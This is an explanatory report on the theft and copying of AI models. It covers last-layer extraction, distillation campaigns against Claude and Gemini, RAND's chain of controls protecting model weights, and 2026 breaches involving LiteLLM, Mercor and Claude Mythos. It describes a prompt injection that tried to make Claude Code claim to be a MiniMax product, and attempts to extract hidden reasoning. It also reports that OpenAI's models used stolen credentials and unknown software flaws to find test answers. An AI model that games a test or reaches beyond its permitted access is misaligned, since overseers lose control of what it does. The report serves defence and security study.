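The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In the LLaMA model with seven billion weights, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2 per cent of the total. In the 65-billion version, the share is 0.4 per cent.

The attack does not reveal the layers below the last one. The rank argument depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication. Earlier layers also apply non-linear functions, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past them. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of losing the last layer. A competitor who learns the model's width can better estimate its total size, which companies often keep secret, but the last layer holds only 2 per cent of the weights, which is not enough to run the model. An attacker who wants all the weights of a large language model cannot get them with the methods in this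 paper and would still have to steal the file.

### Training a student on the answers

Distillation avoids this problem because it copies what the model does and not the weights themselves. Suppose a rival chain of clinics opens an account with the hospital and submits 50,000 patient descriptions. It saves the answers *a*ᵢ and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them:

L(*v*) = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ ℓ( *s*(*x*ᵢ; *v*), *a*ᵢ )

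Here *s* is the student and *v* its weights. This is the ordinary training formula with the hospital model's answers in place of true diagnoses, so the rival does not have to pay doctors to diagnose 50,000 cases. The student can differ in size and design from the hospital's model. It will learn the hospital model's mistakes, and may do badly on kinds of patients the rival never asked about.

A student model learns more from a language model's answers if they include the reasoning, known as the chain of thought. Providers often show customers only a summary of this reasoning, so some attackers try to make the model write it out in full. Others ask the model to grade the student's attempts, then use the grades as rewards to train the student with reinforcement learning.

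Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. The prompts told Gemini to write its internal reasoning in the same language as the user's question. Google concluded from the range of questions that the attacker probably wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning. It attributes such attempts in general to researchers and to private companies around the world, and reports no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed groups it tracks.

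### The campaigns against Claude

Eleven days later, Anthropic made much more specific accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It named three Chinese developers and said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In June it accused a fourth, Alibaba, in a letter to two US senators. A report carried by Euronext dates the Alibaba campaign to between 22 April and 5 June.

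| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the first three companies together | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | | Use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Coding, reasoning, long tasks |

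The Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might need. Anthropic says the pattern becomes visible only across accounts. One of its examples is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. A single customer could have good reason to send it, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

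Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. According to the company, the developers got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

This mixing makes it harder to know who was behind a given request. Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This evidence is consistent with the accusation, but Anthropic's post does not include the underlying records,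 so outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China.

### The warning from three US agencies

The US government took up the accusations on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, released a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign groups, mainly in China. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a technical warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with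 Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed the campaigns.

The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", proxies that hide where a request comes from. They also say the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, the companies reportedly switched to another automatically. MiniMax allegedly used prompt injection to try to convince Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product.

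In their warning, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after the date the agencies give for R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3.

The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, published in December 2024, so only data obtained before then could have made that model cheaper. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were already available, but most of the other models on the list were not.

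The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to download. A company can distil this model without false accounts or proxies, so the model's presence on the list is not evidence of a breach.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Alibaba had not immediately responded to questions about the June letter. The Chinese embassy in Washington, which had called the April memo "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported, now described the talk of distillation as a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that China's progress reflected its own scientific strength and that the United States should stop making unfounded accusations, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’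 theft*. Neither statement addresses the specific claims about accounts and traffic.

### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

The accusers accept that distillation itself is legitimate. Anthropic says developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and Google sells tools for it. The accusers object to companies distilling a competitor's model without permission and, in the Chinese cases, to the use of false accounts and hidden locations.

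Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this a form of intellectual property theft, arguing that a competitor can use a model's answers to obtain the results of expensive research for a fraction of the price. In its June letter, Anthropic called the result a "massive subsidy" for America's rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*.

On the other side, the provider still has its model, and often someone has paid for the answers. The specific rule that both Google and the US agencies cite is the provider's terms of use. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, threatened sanctions for campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some do not. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Anthropic has asked Congress to penalise developers who do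 it, which suggests that existing law does not clearly apply.

Fortune (2026) had already reported in February on the disagreement over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. American developers are in an awkward position because they trained their own models on books and web pages without asking the authors, and have defended this in court as fair use. They can reply that reading a public web page is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names, but that reply is weaker for any developer that trained on pirated books. Google's finding that private companies all over the world attempt distillation suggests that the practice is not peculiar to China, although that does not make it lawful.

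If the reports of the traffic are accurate, there is a strong case for both breach of contract and deception. Whether the copying also counts as theft depends on how much the law protects a model's answers, which the evidence about accounts and proxies cannot settle.

The agencies' proposed response has also drawn criticism. They advise providers who suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, for example by using shallower reasoning or switching to a weaker model without notice, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The Next Web objected that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers, with no way to know. This would be dangerous for the hospital. A clinic that uses the service around the clock could look like a distiller, and its doctors would then unknowingly treat patients on a weaker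 model's advice.

### How much ability a student gains

The American accounts differ on how much the copying achieves. The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development. Anthropic makes the milder claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Kratsios said in April that distilled models do not reach the full ability of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports him as saying that distilled models appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. Both statements can be true if distilled models do well on common tests and worse on other work.

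The published numbers measure what the companies took, so they are of little use for judging how much the companies gained. A few billion distilled tokens cannot replace the first stage of training, which can take trillions of tokens. Anthropic points out that distillation at scale requires advanced chips.

Post-training needs far less data than pretraining. The first stage of OLMo 2's post-training used 939,000 examples. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges with Claude are about 14 times that number, and DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are about a sixth of it. This comparison is rough because one coding task can take dozens of exchanges and Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected. Even so, DeepSeek's figure is modest for what the agencies describe as the core of a company's strategy.

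Barbero and colleagues successfully trained a base model on extracted examples, which is some evidence that such data is useful. But they worked with open models in a laboratory, and a Chinese developer with its own researchers and data might gain less from each additional example. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same base model twice, once with the distilled answers and once without, and compare the results. For the models in dispute, only the accused companies have the data to do this.

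## From a phished developer to stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights file gets the original without paying to train it, whereas a company that distils a rival's model needs millions of answers and gets an imitation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the file.

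Some employees can open the file containing the model's weights because their work requires it. An attacker who takes over one of their accounts can steal the model without knowing anything about machine learning.

### The chain of permissions

In the earlier phishing example, the developer's password was enough to reach the hospital's weights. A larger organisation usually has more steps between an employee's login and the weights. At each step, the attacker uses a permission that someone granted for a good reason, and a different control can stop him.

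| What the attacker does | What he gains | Control that can stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Deceives a developer | A password, or a program of his own on her laptop | Login keys that work only on the genuine website |
| Captures her session or access token | Her identity, for as long as the token is valid | Tokens that expire quickly |
| Opens the code repository, the identity service or the cloud account | Code, settings and often more credentials | Separation of duties |
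| Reads the storage where the weights lie | The ability to open the file | Very few accounts with read access |
| Copies the file to his own machine | A model he can run without limits | Limits on outgoing data |

Anyone who has a password can use it, so many companies also require a one-time code from the employee's phone as a second factor. But a fake login page can collect the code too and pass it to the real website within seconds. RAND cites a criminal service that bypasses such second factors for $400 a month.

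A hardware security key resists this trick. It creates a pair of matching numbers for each website, keeps the private number and gives the website the public one. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, which the key signs with its private number. The signature also covers the page's address, which the browser supplies. A signature made on an imitation page covers the wrong address, so the real website rejects it, even if the page fooled the developer.

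The key protects only the login. A malicious program on her laptop can still copy the session cookie she receives afterwards. An attacker can get such a program onto a computer without deceiving anyone. In a breach of the password manager LastPass, the attacker exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, although a patch had been available for more than two years. The attacker then recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material.

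Short-lived tokens limit the damage, because a token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it the next day. But developers often give automated programs tokens that last for months, since shorter-lived ones require a way to renew them. Revoking a stolen token quickly may not prevent theft. In December 2022, an intruder used a compromised access token to copy repositories belonging to GitHub, where many developers store their code. GitHub revoked the token the next day, but the intruder had already obtained code-signing certificates for two GitHub products. GitHub needed nearly two months to work out what was missing, according to Sophos' *GitHub code signing certificates stolen but will be revoked this week*.

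Separation of duties means that no single account can both request access and approve it. If the hospital's developer can change the training code but cannot give herself permission to read the weights, the attacker has to take over a second account. Emergency accounts can undermine this separation. Experts told RAND that even in well-defended systems, a few people in operations or legal departments may have "break glass" access to all the encryption keys. Some of these departments have little technical expertise, which makes their staff easier targets.

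The number of people with read access matters because the attacker needs only one of them. Suppose that he has a 1 per cent chance of deceiving any given employee, and that the attempts are independent. If *k* employees can read the weights, the chance that he succeeds with at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

With 500 such employees, this is over 99 per cent, and with 20 it is about 18 per cent. Some experts in the RAND study insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of authorised people to roughly the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary, unrealistic or unjustified. A company can partly avoid the choice by giving researchers a restricted interface that lets them run and fine-tune the model, which is all that most of them need, but not copy the weights.

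The controls work together. If *p*₁ is the attacker's chance of completing the first step, *p*₂ his chance of completing the second once he has completed the first, and so on, his chance of completing all five is

P = *p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄ · *p*₅

With a 50 per cent chance at each step, the attacker succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. A control that lowers any one of these chances to 5 per cent reduces his overall chance to 0.3 per cent. But the formula covers only a single attempt along a single route. If a researcher has left a copy of the weights on a poorly protected test server, and the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, his overall chance rises above 10 per cent, however much the hospital has spent on login keys.

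### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND tried to list all the important routes to stealing model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and identified 38 attack vectors. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The evidence comes mostly from attacks on other kinds of companies, since few thefts of weights are known.

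| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Phishing an employee |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Forging login tokens |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction through the interface |
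| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a communication line |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking in to a data centre |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with software the victim uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The phished developer falls under compromised credentials, a category that RAND divides into social engineering, password guessing, using exposed credentials, and using existing illegitimate access to gain more.

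Social engineering means manipulating people, and phishing is its most common form. An attacker can send the same message to thousands of people at almost no cost (mass phishing) or tailor it to a particular person or organisation (spearphishing). In 2022, an attacker breached Uber by using spearphishing to steal credentials and get past the second login factor, then used those credentials to run code on other machines.

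Password guessing works because many people choose the same passwords. RAND cites figures showing that 6 per cent of all passwords are among the 1,000 most common. An attacker who tries those 1,000 on every account at a large company will therefore almost certainly get into some accounts, unless the company bans weak passwords or requires a second factor. Developers also expose credentials on GitHub, where about 5.5 of every 1,000 changes they upload contain an unprotected password, key or similar secret.

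An attacker can use one stolen account to get into others. The thieves who took customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into a heating and ventilation contractor, then used the contractor's access to Target's network. A stolen login can also help with attacks on a model's interface. An employee's account might let the attacker reset the counters that limit how many queries a customer can send, which would make distillation much easier.

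The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for five categories of attacker, ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. Each rating estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if he still needs other methods to reach them. The ratings therefore don't measure how often attackers try or how often they steal the weights.

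Expert opinions varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence, but little on digital attacks. Most experts agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was uncertain. Eight vectors were feasible only for state-level attackers.

RAND thinks these ratings may underestimate the threat. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

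### Five levels of protection

RAND defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table lists only the measures relevant to the route from a developer's login to the weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | A second login factor; no more permissions than each job requires |
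| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions; weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying; approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

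SL2 includes security keys, which give a company a good defence against ordinary phishing. But it does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. An attacker who controls a developer's account has the same access to the storage server as an insider, so the measures that SL3 adds against dishonest employees, such as requiring a second person's approval, also work against an attacker using an honest employee's account.

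Higher security levels also need more independent layers of defence, because an attacker may know of flaws that the software's makers have not yet discovered. Each flaw may let the attacker through one layer. RAND calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs by decrypting them only inside a part of the processor that even the server's administrator cannot read. The experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next major step for weight security, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production use.

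RAND also wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that this would probably require help from the national security community. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Given this disagreement, a company that meets every SL4 requirement still cannot be confident of stopping a state-backed group.

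### Getting a terabyte out

A large model's size makes it harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights) at one byte each makes a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time to copy it is

time = size in bits / speed in bits per second

A one-terabyte file of weights takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a household broadband connection. If the company allows only one gigabyte a day to leave the system, the same file takes 1,000 days.

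| Model | File | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's, 7 billion weights at two bytes | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 14 days |
| A trillion weights at one byte | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 1,000 days |
| The same, rounded to half a byte | 500 GB | 11 hours | 500 days |

Such a cap protects the hospital much less than it protects the developer of a trillion-parameter model, because the hospital's file is so small. An attacker with enough control over the server could shrink a file before copying it by rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantisation), which loses some accuracy. The cap also has to apply to the whole system. If 100 servers were each allowed to send one gigabyte a day, an attacker who controlled all of them could remove the terabyte in ten days.

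Even a theft that takes 1,000 days may succeed if nobody is watching. According to RAND, most groups that carry out long-term, well-resourced intrusions go undetected for years. But a slow theft gives the security team more chances to notice, and the attacker has to keep access the whole time for a model that may be out of date by the end.

The experts interviewed by RAND argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Limiting output is difficult partly because a commercial model has to send answers to its customers. At about four bytes per token, a provider that generated a trillion tokens a day would send out about four terabytes of text. A cap high enough for that traffic would let an attacker copy out a one-terabyte file in six hours.

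A cap therefore works best where little data legitimately needs to leave. The storage holding the master copy of the weights can have a very low limit, since it needs to send the file only to the company's own servers. The servers that run the model need a higher limit, but the company can restrict them to sending text through a narrow, monitored channel. An attacker could still try to disguise weights as answers, but would first need control of a server that has the weights in memory.

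### What the laboratories have promised

Several AI companies have published policies that tie stricter security to more dangerous model capabilities. RAND examined such policies in 2024 and found that they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

Anthropic gave more detail in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard. It announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. Another was a preliminary limit on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, which the company said was useful because the weights are so large. Anthropic aimed the controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so it did not promise to stop foreign intelligence services.

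The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to the same five-level scale when it recommends security for models with particular dangerous capabilities. Both commitments are more than a year old, and companies revise such policies often. They are also the companies' own descriptions of their plans and defences. An outsider cannot tell from them how many accounts can read a given file, or whether anyone has tested the limit on outgoing data by trying to get a model past it.

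### How known models got out

Five well-known cases from 2022 to 2024 show which parts of the chain attackers have used. Only one is known to have involved phishing, and that attempt failed.

| Case | What got out | How | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Source code and model | Breach of a code repository | Unknown |
| Llama, 2023 | Weights | Leak after Meta shared them with researchers | Not needed |
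| Exposed tokens, 2023 | No known theft | Developers left tokens in public code | No |
| Miqu, 2024 | Quantised weights | Leak by a customer's employee | No |
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | Nothing known | Emails to OpenAI staff | Yes, blocked |

NovelAI is a subscription service that writes stories and generates images. Its owner, the American company Anlatan, announced on 6 October 2022 that someone had breached its GitHub repository and leaked its source code. The model leaked as well. In a takedown notice of 30 November, which GitHub (2022) published, Anlatan said that a user was "distributing our model and development code" and that it had caught the same user once before. It asked GitHub to remove one repository and 23 copies that other users had made.

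By December, Anlatan still had not explained how the intruder got in. He may have phished a developer, found a token in public code or exploited a software flaw. The case confirms that a breach at the repository stage can end in the loss of a commercial model. However, NovelAI's image generator was a customised version of Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, rather than a leading model built from scratch.

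Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on the message board 4chan in August 2022, before its release, according to the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 314* (incident 314). Its developer, Stability AI, released the weights to everyone later that month, so the company lost at most a few days of control over them. The database's summary does not include a cause for the leak.

Meta lost control of its first LLaMA models without any known break-in. In February 2023, it announced them and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta had given them to many people outside the company, any of whom could leak them without stealing a login. Security keys and short-lived tokens at Meta would have made no difference, because they protect only the company's own copy.

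The French developer Mistral also had a model leaked. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted it under the name Miqu on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it came from his company and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said it was a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. A watermark may help a company identify which customer leaked a file, but it does not undo the leak.

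RAND cites Llama and Miqu as at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Neither owner reported an attack on its own systems. If the hospital sold its model to clinics as a file to run on their own servers, it would face the same risk, because a leak at any one clinic would expose the weights.

Access tokens left in public code can let strangers into private models without deceiving anyone. In December 2023, the security company Lasso Security reported finding 1,681 valid tokens in code on GitHub and Hugging Face. They gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Lasso found that 655 tokens allowed changes, so a thief could have altered models that other people download. It estimated that an attacker could also have stolen more than 10,000 private models.

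The researchers were testing for a weakness, and they warned the owners. It is unknown whether criminals had already used any of the tokens. A thief who finds a token in public code can skip the first two steps of the chain, because the credential can be copied without deceiving anyone. A login key would not help, because the token works without a login. The useful controls are automatic scans for exposed secrets, early expiry dates, and tokens that can read only what a particular program needs.

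In October 2024, OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a group it suspects of operating from China, had sent emails with malicious attachments to the work and personal addresses of OpenAI employees. The attachments would have installed a program that gives an attacker control of a computer. OpenAI said its security systems had stopped the messages before they reached work inboxes.

The only public account of the attempt comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting its defences as effective. The account is good evidence that attackers try to phish the staff of a leading AI company, but not that this group wanted the weights. Control of an employee's computer could also have given the group emails, code or research plans.

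The list of known cases is too short to show that phishing seldom works against AI companies. It also over-represents leaks by people who wanted others to have the model, because a model posted on a public website is noticed at once, while a government that stole one would want to keep it secret.

### Code thefts in 2026

More recent break-ins show that attackers can still reach code repositories through a developer's machine. On 19 May 2026, GitHub discovered that a malicious extension had compromised the code editor on an employee's device. According to PC Watch's *GitHubが不正アクセス被害。内部リポジトリ約3,800件流出の可能性* (2026), the attackers claimed to have taken about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories, which was consistent with GitHub's findings at that stage. GitHub isolated the device and replaced its most important credentials first, a sensible order because attackers could use any working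 credential in the stolen code to enter other systems.

AI companies have lost code too. A hacker who broke into the music generator Suno exposed its source code and customer data, according to OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026). Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code through a packaging error, with no attacker involved, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code* (2026). Neither summary lists model weights among the losses.

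Stolen credentials also contributed to the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI's models combined them with previously unknown software flaws while looking for the answers to a test. None of these accounts describes an outsider phishing a developer and using that access to steal the weights of a leading model. Such a theft may still have happened, since many state operations remain secret.

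### What a thief can learn without the weights

An attacker who gets only as far as the repository may still find something valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the theft of techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor two years behind that stole all the missing techniques would need only an eighth as much computing power to reach the same performance.

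These techniques are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, many of which need no computer. The experts they consulted considered human intelligence gathering and exploiting weaknesses in the company's staff and procedures highly feasible for attackers of every level, including amateurs. An employee might reveal a technique in casual conversation or a conference talk without realising it is secret.

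The main defence they propose is to divide information so that few people know a whole technique. At the higher levels of protection, this can mean isolated rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. These measures disrupt daily work more than controls on a single file of weights do, so a company might reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its techniques.

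Limits on outgoing data do little to stop an attacker from stealing documents about how a model was trained. A cap of one gigabyte a day would delay the theft of a trillion-parameter model by almost three years, but a 100-kilobyte document explaining how the company trained it would use one ten-thousandth of a day's allowance.

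## Break-ins of 2026: LiteLLM, Claude Mythos and Hugging Face

An attacker can steal an AI company's credentials without deceiving its staff. In 2026, several attackers broke into a supplier or used keys that somebody had left in public. One chain of thefts began with a program that scans software for security flaws and continued through the software package LiteLLM and the data contractor Mercor. It reportedly helped outsiders use Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

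### The poisoned LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that passes requests to language models from many providers. A company that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can send all its requests to LiteLLM, which converts each one to the provider's format and forwards it with that provider's key. Because LiteLLM needs a working key for every provider, a thief who breaks into the machine it runs on can take them all at once. The same machine often holds other credentials, such as keys to the company's cloud storage. A stolen provider key is enough for LLMjacking, and a stolen storage key might give access to the company's own model weights.

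The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. In late February 2026, an autonomous bot stole a privileged GitHub token from Trivy's repository, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used access left over from that breach to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials.

LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new versions, ran Trivy automatically. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's account of the incident by its chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three weaknesses in that system. All its steps shared one environment. The tokens for publishing new versions, which work like passwords, never expired, and any program in the environment could read them. The system also fetched Trivy without specifying a version, so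 it could pick up the poisoned one. The poisoned scanner could therefore read the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the website where Python developers download packages.

The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They bypassed the normal release process, and the code in LiteLLM's public repository stayed clean. The malware searched the victim's machine for cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys (which open remote servers) and the environment variables where developers often keep API keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's but belonged to someone else. Version 1.82.8 also included a type of file that Python reads every time it starts, which can run code even in programs that never use LiteLLM.

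Some victims may not have chosen to install LiteLLM, because other packages install it automatically. Suppose the hospital's developer was building a research assistant with a popular agent framework that depends on LiteLLM. If she had installed the framework that morning without specifying the version of each package, she could have received the poisoned release from PyPI. The malware would have found any storage key on her laptop, including one for the folder containing the diagnostic model.

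FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI, and that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem on GitHub, making it harder for users to warn one another. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but an alert from NHS Digital (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC may be affected, which covers both estimates.

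Customers who used LiteLLM's cloud service or its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software, did not receive the malware. The image pinned every package to an exact version. Many companies that ran LiteLLM as a central gateway, where the most keys would be, therefore escaped the attack. Deleting the package was not enough to clean an infected machine, because the malware also installed a back door that regularly fetched more programs. LiteLLM advised affected users to replace every credential on those machines.

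Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that TeamPCP, which it tracks as UNC6780, had claimed responsibility for compromising both Trivy and LiteLLM. TeamPCP made money from stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs.

### Mercor and the four-terabyte claim

Mercor recruits people to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and was reportedly valued at $10 billion in October 2025. Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (2026) that the company confirmed a breach at the end of March 2026 and attributed it to the LiteLLM compromise. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign.

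The extortion group Lapsus$ listed Mercor on its leak site and offered the data at auction. According to SecurityWeek, the group advertised over four terabytes, including candidates' profiles, video interviews, source code, passwords and keys. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that 939 gigabytes of this was supposedly source code. But The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* says the group claimed only hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor had confirmed neither figure when these reports appeared, and Lapsus$ had a reason to exaggerate because it was selling the data.

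The larger figure, four terabytes, is at least physically possible. Copying that much data at 100 megabits a second takes about 3.7 days, and roughly six days passed between the poisoned release and the listing. The volume is a poor measure of how sensitive the data was, because video interviews take up far more space than passwords.

The reports attribute the poisoning of LiteLLM to TeamPCP, while Lapsus$ claimed to have data from Mercor. SecurityWeek cites reports that TeamPCP had partnered with Lapsus$ to profit from its campaign, which fits Google's description of TeamPCP's business. It remains unclear whether Lapsus$ entered Mercor's systems itself with a stolen credential or received data that TeamPCP had already copied. The reports also do not establish which credential gave access to Mercor's systems.

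For AI developers, a breach at a data contractor can expose trade secrets as well as personal data. Barbero and colleagues had to extract imperfect copies of post-training examples from a model, whereas someone inside a contractor's systems might find the original files. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach. The inventory that Lapsus$ advertised does not include model weights.

### Access to Claude Mythos

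In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited number of companies and non-profit organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outsiders soon gained access too, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors reportedly used legitimate access to the company's services to reach the model, then shared it with a small group.

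The group apparently needed the model's online address as well as the contractor's access. It reportedly guessed the address from the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models, which it knew from the Mercor data. At the hospital, a contractor who is allowed to test "diagnosis-2025" might try "diagnosis-2026". This guess should do no harm, because the server should check whether the contractor may use the newer model. If Bloomberg's account is right, this check was missing or too broad, and only the secrecy of the model's name kept people with the contractor's access from using it.

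Tom's Hardware describes people using a running model, although its statement that the breach "may have exposed" several of Anthropic's proprietary models could suggest stolen files. The group asked Mythos for simple things such as websites and avoided questions about cybersecurity, so that Anthropic would not notice them and shut off their access. This caution is good evidence that the group had black-box access and no copy of the weights, because Anthropic cannot switch off a model on someone else's computer.

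The group could still have done harm with that access, by using Mythos to look for flaws in other people's software or by collecting its answers to train another model. It is not reported to have done either, but this rests largely on what the group chose to disclose. The account quotes no statement from Anthropic confirming how the outsiders got in, what they reached or when the company noticed. Mercor has acknowledged that it was breached, but the role of its data is less certain.

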